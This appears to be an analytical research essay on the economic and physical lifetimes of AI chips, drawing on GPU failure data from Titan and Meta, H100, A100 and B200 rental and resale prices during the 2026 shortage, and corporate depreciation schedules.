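The derivation also assumed that anyone can buy new chips. When chipmakers can't meet demand, owners of new chips have no need to undercut owners of old ones, and the price of computation stops following hardware progress.

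In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, Patel explains how the H100's rental price depends on the supply of new chips. Every two years or so, Nvidia triples or quadruples performance and raises the price by half or doubles it. If the supply of new chips were unlimited, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would rent for $1 in 2026 and about 70 cents in 2027. If supply is limited, the rental price depends on how much a customer can earn from the chip. Patel thinks this amount has risen because newer AI models are better and cheaper to run, so the same H100 now produces more output, and that output is more valuable. Patel concludes that an H100 was worth more in 2026 than three years earlier.

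Rents moved in the direction Patel describes. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), from SemiAnalysis, the research firm Patel founded, reports that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Jensen Huang had joked in March 2025 that "you couldn't give Hoppers away", meaning chips of the H100's generation, once Blackwell was shipping in volume.

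By the remaining-life formula, a rent that has risen 38% takes ln(1.38)/0.3, or 1.1 years, to fall back to where it was. The rent would also have fallen during the five months in which it rose. The rise therefore extends the chip's life by about a year and a half, even if rents resume their old decline immediately afterwards. If rents instead stay flat for a year, the chip's life is extended by a year.

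Shortages can also delay replacement by raising the price of new chips. SemiAnalysis reports that memory prices rose sharply in early 2026, that server makers raised prices by even more, and that some operators postponed or abandoned new clusters as a result. In the model, a permanent increase in the price of new chips from $40,000 to $60,000 lengthens the lifetime from 7.3 years to 8.4.

Many AI chips have stayed in service for a long time. Analysts at Alpine Macro noted that Google was running seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation (Fortune, 2025). The cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip came out, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. These chips evidently earn more than they cost to run, but their use during a shortage is weak evidence of how long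 they would stay in service if new chips were plentiful.

The Alpine Macro analysts also attribute long chip lifetimes to better software, which they say has made the A100 two to three times as productive as it was at launch. As with better algorithms, this extends the A100's lifetime only to the extent that newer chips don't get the same gain. If software doubled the output of the old chip alone, its lifetime would increase by 2.3 years at a g of 0.3.

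Sources disagree about whether power or chips are scarcer. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), which describes a 150-megawatt cluster of 83,000 GB200s, says that power has overtaken chips as the main limit on AI. Patel thinks the United States can solve its power problem and that chip manufacturing will be the tighter limit by 2030. The answer matters for chip lifetimes because a power shortage gives owners a reason to remove old chips, while a chip shortage gives them a reason to keep them. Where both are scarce, owners probably keep their old chips, since removing one gains them nothing if they can't get a new one.

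A shortage can end quickly. If supply caught up with demand, the price of computation would fall to the full cost of the newest chips, and chips that were profitable only because of the shortage would all become unprofitable at about the same time. A forecaster who assumes ten-year lifetimes because A100s are busy today could then overestimate the computation available.

### Failures and new generations

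Some chips fail before they become obsolete. If a fraction δ of the surviving chips fails beyond repair each year, a buyer discounts future earnings at i + δ instead of i, because the chip may fail before it earns them. Whelan's version of the equation includes this term.

Failures raise the price of computation, because revenue from the surviving chips has to cover the cost of the failed ones too. The higher price makes the survivors worth running for slightly longer. *GATE* assumes that 0.3 of the stock is lost each year, a rate it takes from GPU failures on the Titan supercomputer. With g also at 0.3, survivors would retire at 8.5 years instead of 7.3, but the average chip would last only 3.1 years, and a new chip would initially have to earn $32,300 a year instead of $22,400. Zeoli cites replacement rates below 1% a year for newer GPUs. At 1%, failures have little effect, and the average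 chip lasts 7.1 years.

*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) measures a group of chips against the best available at each moment and finds that their relative output shrinks as e^(−(δ+g)t), where δ is the failure rate and g is the rate at which new chips improve. If g is 0.3 and chips never fail, running a chip for 7.3 years contributes about as much as three years of always having the newest chip. With a failure rate of 0.3 as well, it contributes the equivalent of 1.6 years. Although the two rates add in this formula, the best age to retire a surviving chip falls with g and rises with δ.

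Hardware also improves in steps. Suppose a new generation arrives every two years with 1.8 times the price-performance, which averages out to a g of 0.3. A chip's earnings then stay level for two years and drop by 45% when the next generation arrives. For the illustrative chip, the fourth drop takes earnings below the running cost, so owners retire it eight years after its generation came out, no matter when they bought it. A chip bought a year after release therefore lasts seven years, and retirements come in waves.

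Owners who expect a new generation of chips soon have a reason to wait for it. Suppose a launch is six months away when the chip in the slot worth $5,500 a year reaches its best retirement age of 4.7 years. Keeping the chip until then costs the owner only about $300, because its earnings have just begun to fall short of what the slot could bring in. Replacing it at once would fill the slot for years with a chip that is about to be outclassed. Yatsenko and Hritonenko (2008), in *Technological breakthroughs and asset replacement*, find that an expected breakthrough causes irregularities in the best lifetimes well before it happens, which they call "anticipation echoes".

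*An opportunity to improve Data Center Efficiency* (2025) compares server upgrade plans in a case study and finds that varying the time between upgrades to take account of future servers balances performance, cost and environmental impact better than a fixed schedule. But owners have to guess what the next generation will offer and when they can get it. Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX chip in September 2025 and had apparently dropped it by the following March, according to *GTC 2026 recap*. An owner who had kept old chips running while waiting for it would have had to make a new plan.

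## How long chips work and stay in service

With g at 0.3, the illustrative chip is worth running for 7.3 years if it keeps working that long. The best-known claim about the physical life of data-centre GPUs is that they wear out in one to three years. If that were true, most would wear out before they became obsolete.

### The one-to-three-year claim

The claim spread through Shilov's article *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, on the technology site Tom's Hardware. Shilov reported that GPUs in cloud data centres run at 60% to 70% utilisation and at that rate typically last one to two years, or three at most. The source was the unnamed Google architect whose remark an anonymous investor posted in October 2024. Shilov acknowledged being unable to verify the architect's name, but thought the claim had merit because modern GPUs give off 700 watts or more of heat.

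The architect's remark is vaguer than the article's version of it. As Goedecke quotes it, the architect was talking about GPUs under constant high utilisation "for a year or two" and guessed that "the lifespan will be three years at most". The "year or two" seems to describe how long the chip is heavily used, but the article presents it as how long a typical chip survives.

The architect gave no failure counts, and Goedecke argues that someone who knew how often Google's GPUs fail would probably have given the number. Goedecke also thinks the screenshot came from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer technical questions, which gives them a reason to sound certain.

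Later articles have repeated the claim without adding evidence. Sayers (2026), in *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*, cites the same remark and calculates that one large data centre could get through 300,000 GPUs in the time a gaming PC gets through one. The article also names Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, as the source for the company's old TPUs running at 100% utilisation. TPUs are not GPUs, and Sayers attributes their long lives to their specialised design. But Vahdat is a better source on Google's hardware than an anonymous one, because he is named and is responsible for that hardware.

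### Why an interruption is not a dead chip

Shilov also cites failure data from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 405B language model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, 419 unexpected interruptions stopped the training run. Faults in GPUs and the links between them caused 148, and faults in the GPUs' memory caused 72. (Shilov gives the 148 as 30.1% of the total, but it is 35%, so either the count or the percentage is wrong.)

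The GPUs ran for about 2,420 GPU-years in total, so 220 faults come to about 9% a year. Shilov treats this as the GPU failure rate and extends it to 27% over three years. Even at that rate, about three-quarters of the chips would still be working after three years, which contradicts the article's headline.

The true rate of permanent failure among Meta's chips was probably much lower, because most faults don't destroy a chip. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs exchange results after every step, so a single GPU that stops responding holds up all the others. The operator then restarts the job from the last saved copy of the model, and the faulty GPU may need only a reset. Meta's run had a GPU or memory fault about every six hours, which averages to one fault per GPU every eleven years.

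*Story of Two GPUs* (2025) examines errors on Delta, a cluster of A100s and H100s at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications. Across all the GPUs, errors persisted for a total of 320 GPU-hours, and the longest-lasting 5% of errors accounted for 291 of those hours. Even one GPU in each of Delta's 206 servers with A100-generation GPUs would supply 1.8 million GPU-hours a year. When a GPU needs a reset, the staff restart the whole server, which also stops its other GPUs.

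The 320 hours leave out the work that users lose when their jobs crash, which in a big training run can far exceed the time lost to the fault itself. If a restart took Meta half an hour, one interruption would waste about 8,200 GPU-hours. Unreliable chips can therefore be expensive even if they rarely need replacing. But the lifetime of chips depends on how often the operator has to replace them. At 1% a year, the upper end of the replacement rates Zeoli cites for newer GPUs, Meta would have replaced about 24 GPUs during the 54 days, compared with 220 GPU and memory faults.

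However, 54 days is too short to show whether chips wear out. A GPU might run well for three years and then start to fail, which would show up only in machines that have run for longer.

### What happened to Titan's GPUs

Titan, the Oak Ridge supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, provides the best public record of GPUs ageing. It had 18,688 GPUs, according to HPCwire's *OLCF Bids Farewell to Its Titan Supercomputer* (2019), one in each of the small computers, or nodes, that it was made of.

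*GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, by Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, reports that Titan's GPUs at first failed about once a week, when Oak Ridge had projected one failure a day. The rate began to climb in the second half of 2015, and at its worst Titan was losing 12 nodes a day. Oak Ridge, Nvidia and the machine's maker, Cray, eventually found a manufacturing fault on the card that carries the GPU chip. The chip was sound, but staff couldn't easily repair the card, so they had to replace the whole unit.

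Nvidia had stopped making that GPU. Oak Ridge still obtained enough units to replace about 9,500 GPUs by July 2017, and it chose which to replace using an Nvidia model that predicted failures from age, position and exposure to heat.

Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020), in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of Titan's records. *GATE* draws on the study for its failure rate of 0.3 a year, based on an average of about 2.8 years before a Titan GPU failed. At that rate, only 41% of GPUs would survive for three years. But Goedecke reads one of the study's charts as showing that more than 95% of GPUs in the coolest part of each cabinet survived that long.

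Most of the conflict comes from GPUs that never failed. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reanalyses the records of 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge installed before 2016. Of these, 4,220 failed in one of the two main ways, by corrupting memory or losing contact with the rest of the node. The other 15,099 had not failed in either way when their records ended.

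These records cover about 100,000 GPU-years across more than 30,000 GPUs, or about 3.3 years per GPU. The average time in service would therefore have been about three years even if no GPU had ever failed. Many of the GPUs have short records only because staff installed them late or removed them early. The 2.8 years looks like this kind of average, so it is a poor estimate of how long a GPU would have lasted if left in place.

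The 4,220 failures in 100,000 GPU-years of service give a failure rate of about 4% a year. This is somewhat too low for the older GPUs, because the total includes time from newer GPUs, which seldom failed. Subtracting the most time the newer GPUs could have contributed raises the rate to about 7%, still less than a quarter of *GATE*'s.

But the 95% figure overstates the GPUs' durability, because it covers only the bottom third of each cabinet, where the cold air came in, and stops at three years. Min and colleagues find that failures were most common at around three and a half years. On Goedecke's reading, six-year survival in the same bottom third ranged from above 60% in the worst positions to above 90% in the best. Staff also preemptively replaced the GPUs they thought most likely to fail, which may have made the GPUs look more durable than they were. According to Goedecke, Ostrouchov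 and colleagues try to correct for this.

Titan's failure rate changed so much that no single average describes it well. These yearly rates follow from the counts that Zimmer and colleagues give:

| GPUs | Failures | Share of GPUs per year |
|---|---|---|
| All 18,688, early years | 1 a week | 0.3% |
| All 18,688, at the worst point | 12 a day | 23% |
| 9,188 old GPUs still in place after the replacements | 5 a day | 20% |
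| 9,500 replacement GPUs | 1 a day | 4% |

The last two rows come from a simplified example that Zimmer and colleagues use to plan job assignments. *GATE*'s rate is higher than the worst point in the table. The 95% survival in the coolest positions mostly reflects the good years.

Some of the failures in the table did not permanently break a GPU. Healthy GPUs occasionally produce the same memory errors as failing ones, so staff at first waited for several errors before removing a GPU. *SSH-Net* (2026), another reanalysis, counts only each GPU's first failure because one failure can cause others. It also confirms that GPUs at the top of a cabinet, where the air was warmest, tended to fail sooner than those at the bottom.

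Heat seems to have mattered outside the mass replacement too. *Scalable Structural Estimation of Networked Infrastructure* (2026) excludes replacements that Oak Ridge made because of manufacturing defects or warranty programmes. The estimated benefit of keeping a GPU fell with age about three times as fast in the hottest positions as in the coolest. Staff were also more likely to replace a GPU if they had replaced one nearby the month before, perhaps because they already had the equipment open. A removal can therefore depend on the maintenance schedule as well as the chip's condition.

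Oak Ridge kept thousands of the less reliable GPUs running. A job using 4,000 of them would be hit by a failure every 11 hours on average, compared with every 57 hours on the replacements, so staff began scheduling large jobs on the newer GPUs and small jobs on the older ones. On one old GPU, a job would be hit by a failure only about once every five years. Most owners of ageing chips can do the same if they have enough small jobs.

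How much these failure rates matter depends on how long the chips would be worth running anyway. For the illustrative chip, with g at 0.3 and interest at 10%, constant failure rates give these results:

| Chips that fail each year | Still working after 3 years | Average time in service |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, the upper end of Zeoli's replacement rates | 97% | 7.1 years |
| 4%, Titan's replacement GPUs | 89% | 6.5 years |
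| 9%, if every GPU fault in Meta's run had been fatal | 76% | 5.5 years |
| 30%, the rate in *GATE* | 41% | 3.1 years |

At any of the first three rates, at least half of the chips would still be working when they became uneconomic to run. The main risk is another hidden defect like Titan's, which appeared only after years of normal operation and affected thousands of cards at about the same time. The H100 and its successors are too new to rule out such a defect. They also draw more power than Titan's GPUs, although many have better cooling.

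### How long operators keep their chips

Operators' practices provide evidence from more recent hardware. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) uses a ten-year lifetime to spread out the manufacturing emissions of the GPUs in Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. The paper reports that GPUs there spend five to six years in intensive use, busy 85% to 94% of the time, and then do lighter work for several more years.

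The ten-year figure for Jean Zay's 1,456 H100s is a projection, since the centre installed them only in 2024. The researchers also don't report how many older GPUs failed. Even so, five or six years of nearly constant work is hard to reconcile with a three-year maximum. A commercial owner might not keep chips as long, because a public centre that gives computing time to scientists has less reason to replace a working chip with a more profitable one.

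Another example is Summit, which replaced Titan at Oak Ridge and ran more than 27,000 V100s from 2018 to 2024. Goedecke found no sign that the laboratory had bought a second set. Goedecke also mentions an online comment that a university cluster lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years, or under 4% a year, but the comment is no better sourced than the architect's remark.

Cloud companies publish some retirement dates for old GPU models. Microsoft's Azure set August and September 2023 for retiring its machines with Nvidia's K80, P100 and P40, according to MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule*. Nvidia released the K80 in 2014 and the other two in 2016, so the designs were about seven to nine years old. The chips themselves were younger, because a cloud company installs a model some time after its release and may keep buying it for years. Azure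 retired all three at almost the same time despite their different ages, which suggests a business decision rather than a wave of failures.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had not retired any A100 servers by February 2026, according to its chief executive, whom Goedecke cites. The A100 came out in 2020, so the oldest of those servers could have been nearly six years old. Goedecke points out that AWS might have had a stock of unused A100s to swap in. It could also have replaced failed GPUs while keeping the servers, so the servers' age doesn't show how long the GPUs lasted. Similarly, Vahdat's statement about Google's TPUs doesn't show how many of the original chips survived, because "100% utilisation" describes only the TPUs that remain.

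Both companies also benefit if investors believe that chips last a long time, because the companies spread the cost of their chips over many years in their accounts. Their statements are still good evidence against a three-year maximum, but they can't show how many chips fail before six or eight years.

A chip can do different jobs over its life. MBI Deep Dives describes a company that buys an A100 in 2021 to train large models, switches it in 2024 to answering queries that need a fast response, and switches it again in 2026 to cheap bulk work. On this account, the chip stays useful for six or seven years instead of the two that people often assume. The first stage is the easiest to measure because developers publish the models they train.

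### How long a chip trains the largest models

Epoch AI has measured the "frontier lifespan" of chips, which starts when the manufacturer releases a chip design and ends when a developer publishes the last known frontier model trained on it. Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it ranked among the ten largest by training computation when it came out.

Epoch AI combined its databases of notable AI models and AI hardware, leaving out gaming cards, to get 149 frontier models and 14 chip designs. If a developer trained a model on more than one design, Epoch AI counted each design.

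A design that is still training frontier models doesn't have a final date yet. Epoch AI therefore excluded any design that a developer had used for a frontier model published in the previous seven months. It chose seven months because, among the V100 and later designs, 95% of the gaps between one frontier model and the next on the same design were no longer than that. This removed two designs and left twelve:

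| Chip designs | Number | Median frontier lifespan | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the V100 | 7 | 2.6 years | 0.6 to 3.7 years |
| V100 and later | 5 | 3.9 years | 2.3 to 4.5 years |
| All | 12 | 2.7 years | 0.6 to 4.5 years |

Epoch AI prefers the 3.9-year figure for today's chips. Before the V100, developers spread their largest training runs over many chip designs, and each design trained 2.1 frontier models on average. The V100 and later designs trained an average of 9.3 each.

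The median is based on five designs, so adding one could change it. Excluding designs still in use probably makes the median too low, because the longest-lived designs are the most likely to still be in use at the time of the count. If both excluded designs last more than 3.9 years, the median of all seven will be between 3.9 and 4.5 years. Using publication dates has the opposite effect, because developers often announce a model weeks or months after they finish training it.

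Epoch AI could not identify the chips used for 24 of 88 frontier models, which adds some uncertainty, though it worked out that 15 of those 24 could not affect the result. It doesn't explain why it counts 88 models here when the dataset has 149.

The frontier lifespan would be a poor estimate of how long a chip stays in service. It begins at the design's release, but buyers install chips later. If a design had the median lifespan, a developer who installed a cluster 18 months after release would get 2.4 years of frontier training from it. The end of the lifespan is also unrelated to wear. As the largest training runs grow, a model needs more computation each year to rank in the top ten, so a cluster can drop out of frontier training while still working as well as when it was new.

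Epoch AI's results for a wider set of models show that the measure has little to do with durability. For all notable models, not just the ten largest, the median lifespan of the V100 and later designs falls to 2.1 years, with a range from 0.3 to 6.5. The median is lower because the wider set includes less popular chips, which developers soon stopped using. A design with a lifespan of 0.3 years trained its last notable model within about four months of release, far too soon for the chips to have worn out.

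Epoch AI assumes that the A100 will never train another frontier model, which puts its frontier lifespan at 4.5 years at most. But AWS says it has kept all its A100 servers, and CoreWeave's contract for A100s runs until nine years after the chip's release.

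## What old chips rent and sell for, and how companies write them down

Amazon's A100s are still in service, but that doesn't show how much they earn. Rents and resale prices are better evidence of that. The hourly rent on an old chip gives its current earnings, the R in the lifetime formula, and the rate at which the rent falls shows how quickly newer chips are making the old one obsolete. A resale price also reflects how buyers expect rents to change.

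Rents are better evidence of what old chips are worth than sale prices, because owners rent out far more chips than they sell. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) explains in *The Second Contract* that operators seldom move a rack once it has power and cooling. Loan agreements also forbid CoreWeave and two similar companies, IREN and Nscale, from selling GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. So when a customer's contract ends, the owner rents out the same machine again. The owner will accept any price that beats leaving the rack idle, and the customer will pay up to what it would cost to provide the same computing time for itself.

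### How the H100's rent fell and rose again

The longest dated record of H100 rents is in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. One of its series covers one-year contracts and comes from a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers, sellers and neoclouds, which are companies that mainly rent out GPUs. The other is a composite that mixes survey results with prices from large clouds, neoclouds and online marketplaces, and gives the large clouds more weight. These are dollars per hour, with the middle of the surveyed range for the contracts:

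| Period | One-year contract | Composite index |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $3.05 | – |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.98 | $6.62 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.80 | $5.78 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $2.00 | $3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.95 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.78 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.40 | – |

Up to October 2025, the contract rent fell at a rate of 0.23 a year, or about 21%. The composite fell at 0.41 a year, or 34%. Neither series adjusts for inflation, so both should be compared with unadjusted growth in price-performance, which is 0.34 by Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures and 0.37 by Epoch AI's. The contract rent fell more slowly than price-performance grew, while the composite fell slightly faster.

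Part of the composite's fall came from the end of a shortage. It fell from 2.2 times the contract rent in late 2023 to 1.7 times by October 2025, so some of what looks like obsolescence was a shrinking premium for getting a chip at short notice. The chip's estimated remaining life depends heavily on which series is used. An H100 rented for 6,132 hours a year at $1.70 an hour brings in $10,400, or 4.2 times the illustrative running cost. It would be worth running for another 6.2 years if its rent kept falling at 0.23 a year, but only 3.5 years at 0.41.

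Contract rents then rose 41% in six months, a pace that would double them in a year. Measured by rent, the H100 gained value over those six months. From early 2023 to April 2026, its contract rent fell by only about 8% a year on average.

The composite index did not capture the turn in the market. SemiAnalysis explains that providers set fixed prices for on-demand rental and rarely change them, so in a shortage the chips sell out before the price moves. On-demand H100s had sold out by February 2026. An index that relies partly on posted prices can stay flat even when no chips are available at those prices.

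Other indices show rents still rising later in the year. Silicon Data, which tracks GPU prices, put the H100 at $2.10 an hour on 17 December 2025, according to Princeton CITP, and at $2.82 by 10 October 2026, according to the updated version of IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price 2026* (2025). That is a rise of 0.36 a year in natural-log terms, about as fast as hardware progress alone would have pushed the rent down. On Ornn, a platform for trading computing time, the H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September, 정 reports.

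These indices give different levels for rents. In mid-October 2026, actual H100 rentals from neoclouds averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A forecaster who switched from the first measure to the second could mistake the gap for a 29% rise in rents.

There is less data on the A100. Silicon Data put its rent at $1.35 an hour in December 2025, which was 64% of the H100's, although its peak speed on 16-bit numbers is only about a third of the H100's. The A100 therefore rented for about twice as much per unit of peak speed. Memory is a likely reason, since it has improved much more slowly than FLOP/s.

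### What used chips sell for

Published prices for used A100s differ by a factor of more than four. Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) puts them at $2,800 to $4,500 in April 2026, down from $10,000 to $15,000 new in 2023. The midpoint fell by about 0.44 a year. Introl's *Secondary GPU Markets*, written before the B200 was generally available, gives $8,000 to $12,000 for the 40-gigabyte version and up to $18,000 for the 80-gigabyte one. Both companies have a commercial interest in the used-hardware market. Laurent's *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) puts refurbished 40-gigabyte units at around $7,800 and warns that such figures are asking prices, which vary with the seller and the chip's condition.

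In the lifetime model, an A100 is worth about $8,400 if it earns $1.35 an hour for 6,132 hours a year, it costs $0.40 an hour to run, its rent falls at a rate of 0.3 a year, and interest is 10%. If Standard Mobile Company's prices are typical, buyers were paying half that or less. They may have expected to rent the chips out for fewer hours, or they may have had to spend the difference on servers, networking and installation.

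Local shortages can also sharply raise the price of old chips. In China, A100 servers tripled in price to as much as $82,000 after the authorities cracked down on smuggling, according to *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026). If each server holds the usual eight GPUs, that is about $10,000 per chip, up from around $3,400.

Used B200s were worth 158% of the launch price about a year after the chip began shipping, according to 金融界's *新数据显示英伟达B200二手残值达首发价158%，直线折旧在AI加速器市场明显失效* (2026), a Chinese financial site's AI-generated report on data from Silicon Data. The report appeared in September 2026, although later accounts sometimes date the figure to October. It also says that the B200's rent rose 50% to 80% between January and August, but the prices it gives, from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80, amount to a rise of 10% to 20%, which is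 a reason to treat the resale figure with some caution. The launch price is uncertain too. IntuitionLabs puts a B200 at $30,000 to $50,000, so 158% could mean $47,000 to $79,000.

Still, the figure is plausible. Suppose that a B200 cost $50,000 at launch, plus $18,000 for its share of the server and network. At Silicon Data's October rent of $5.93 an hour, and with rents falling at 0.3 a year from then on, the lifetime model values the installed chip at about $67,000, close to the $68,000 it cost new. To break even, a buyer who paid 158% of the chip's launch price would need rents to stay level for about fourteen months before they started to fall. So the price mostly reflects how long buyers expected the shortage to last.

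### Why rents rose, and whether they can stay high

Demand for compute jumped in early 2026, and supply fell short. The annualised revenue of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in one quarter, according to SemiAnalysis. High memory prices were holding back new clusters, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Some owners renewed H100 contracts at the rates customers had agreed to two or three years earlier.

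Better models also let each chip-hour earn more, as Patel argued. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI tools return five to ten times what users spend on them, and concludes that rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. Its evidence is largely its own experience, and a research firm that uses AI heavily isn't a typical customer. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for freely downloadable models keeps older GPUs useful. It finds that the cheapest of these models completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a closed model of similar ability. Ornn sells data on GPU prices and runs a market in computing time, so it benefits from interest in old chips.

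In April 2026, buyers expected the shortage to continue. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that, in Silicon Data's estimates of future rents, long contracts weren't always cheaper than on-demand rental, because some companies paid extra to be sure of getting chips later. Customers who expected rents to fall at 0.3 a year would have demanded a discount for committing to a long contract.

*AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports several signs that the rental market was cooling by late November. SpaceX, which rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic and Google, cut the price of small Blackwell clusters from about $15 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic chose not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, the H100's successor with more memory, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants at about $5 per GPU-hour, about 23% below the market rate. On Ornn's index, B200 prices had fallen 9% and H200 prices 16% since early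 November. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* adds that brokers have seen AI start-ups quietly looking for tenants.

These prices have fallen from a very high peak. Even SpaceX's discounted $5 is more than the $4.56 an H200 rented for on Ornn in early September. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, puts the B200's rent in early December at $8.92 according to Ornn, up from $6.38 three months before, and at $6.62 according to SemiAnalysis, up from $5.52. Researchers at Ornn and Silicon Data told reporters that demand hadn't weakened. A new American rule had stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centres, but the head of one neocloud estimated this would free only about a gigawatt of capacity, too little to cause a severe glut.

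JPMorgan forecast in June that shipments of AI chips would grow 43%, from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. The same forecast put growth in 2026 at 61%, yet rents rose that year. Whether there is a glut in 2027 depends on whether demand keeps growing as fast as supply.

Some evidence suggests that it won't. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the price of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI developers charge for, plunged in 2026 while GPU rents rose. Customers used much more AI, but their spending slowed sharply, and it slowed fastest at the companies that use AI most. Phillips concludes that the industry's costs exceed its prices by a growing margin, but doesn't account for how many tokens a chip produces in an hour. According to Parekh, B200 rents have risen 48% since late August and Anthropic's token prices have fallen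 49%, so a company renting B200s to sell tokens at those prices would need 2.9 times as many tokens from each chip-hour to keep rent at the same share of its revenue. Nearly tripling the output of the same chip in three months would be remarkable. Software does raise output quickly, and SemiAnalysis says that Blackwell chips now produce 30 times as many tokens per second as Hopper chips did a year ago, but much of that gain comes from the newer chip. If developers can't raise output enough, either token prices have to stop falling or rents have to come down.

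For a multi-year forecast, it is safer to treat the 2026 rise as a delay in depreciation than as its end, because the shortage did not slow the improvement of new chips.

### How companies write chips down

Companies call a chip's accounting life its "useful life", and they nearly always spread the cost over it in equal amounts, a method called straight-line depreciation. Company filings up to 2025 give these lives for servers:

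| Company | Useful life | Latest changes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 or 6 years | From 5 to 6 in 2024, then back to 5 for some servers in 2025 |
| Microsoft | 6 years | From 4 in mid-2022 |
| Alphabet | 6 years | From 4 in 2023 |
| Meta | 5.5 years | From 5 in 2025 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | From 5 in 2023 |
| Nebius | 4 years | None |

Amazon shortened the estimated useful life of some of its servers because AI was speeding up technological change, but Meta lengthened its estimate in the same month. The large companies' figures also cover ordinary servers, which improve more slowly than accelerators, so a six-year life isn't an estimate for GPUs alone. Figures from the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius are more informative because both companies mainly rent out Nvidia GPUs, yet one spreads the cost over 50% more years than the other.

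According to Cape Fear Advisors, CoreWeave's lenders also assume that chips depreciate in a straight line to zero over six years. Lenders have their own money at risk, so their assumption is better evidence than a company's estimate of its own costs. But neoclouds often borrow against a signed contract and repay the loan over the contract's term, so a lender may not care much what a chip earns in its sixth year.

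Straight-line depreciation differs from the fall in market value even when the company gets the lifetime right, because a chip loses most of its value early. The illustrative chip, with g at 0.3, is worth running for 7.3 years, longer than any life in the table. Yet for five years its book value on a six-year schedule is higher than its market value in the model:

| Age | Book value | Market value | Charged that year | Value lost that year |
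|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $33,300 | $26,400 | $6,700 | $13,600 |
| 2 years | $26,700 | $16,700 | $6,700 | $9,700 |
| 3 years | $20,000 | $9,900 | $6,700 | $6,800 |
| 4 years | $13,300 | $5,300 | $6,700 | $4,600 |
| 5 years | $6,700 | $2,400 | $6,700 | $2,900 |
| 6 years | $0 | $700 | $6,700 | $1,700 |

Over the chip's whole life, the two methods charge the same total. A company that bought the same number of chips every year would report about the right expense, because charges that are too high on its old chips would offset those that are too low on its new ones. A fast-growing company has mostly new chips, so it reports too little expense. If its purchases grow by 50% a year and reach $100 billion, its chips lose about $63 billion of value that year, but it reports a charge of $46 billion.

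Actual rents have moved market values much more abruptly than the model's smooth decline. Take an H100 that a neocloud bought for $40,000 installed in December 2023 and depreciates over six years. These are its values if rents fall at 0.3 a year from each date:

| Date | Silicon Data rent | Book value | Value implied by rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $2.10 | $26,700 | $18,000 |
| October 2026 | $2.82 | $21,300 | $28,100 |

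The book value was about 50% above the market value in December 2025 and 25% below it ten months later. Rent had risen by 34%, which raised the chip's value by 56% because running costs stayed the same and the owner kept the whole increase. In September 2026, Silicon Data similarly found that A100s and H100s were worth far more than three-year or five-year straight-line depreciation schedules would imply, according to 金融界.

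### The dispute over $176 billion

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, argues that large technology companies inflate their profits by assuming that chips last too long. Burry estimates that they will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, according to Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*

Burry's estimate comes to about $59 billion a year. In the example of the growing company, the shortfall is nearly 18% of the year's purchases, so a $59 billion shortfall would require purchases of about $330 billion. The four largest American cloud companies planned roughly that much capital spending for 2025, although their figure includes buildings. The estimate is therefore reasonable if chips lose value as the model predicts, and it doesn't require them to wear out or become useless within two or three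 years. The market rents of 2026 are a bigger problem for the estimate, because old chips gained value for much of that year.

Rajgopal points out that depreciation rules require a company to spread what it paid for a chip over the period in which it expects to use it, and don't require it to follow the market price. The market price affects the accounts only when the company writes the chip down. Under American rules, it must do so if the future cash from the equipment, without discounting for interest, adds up to less than the book value.

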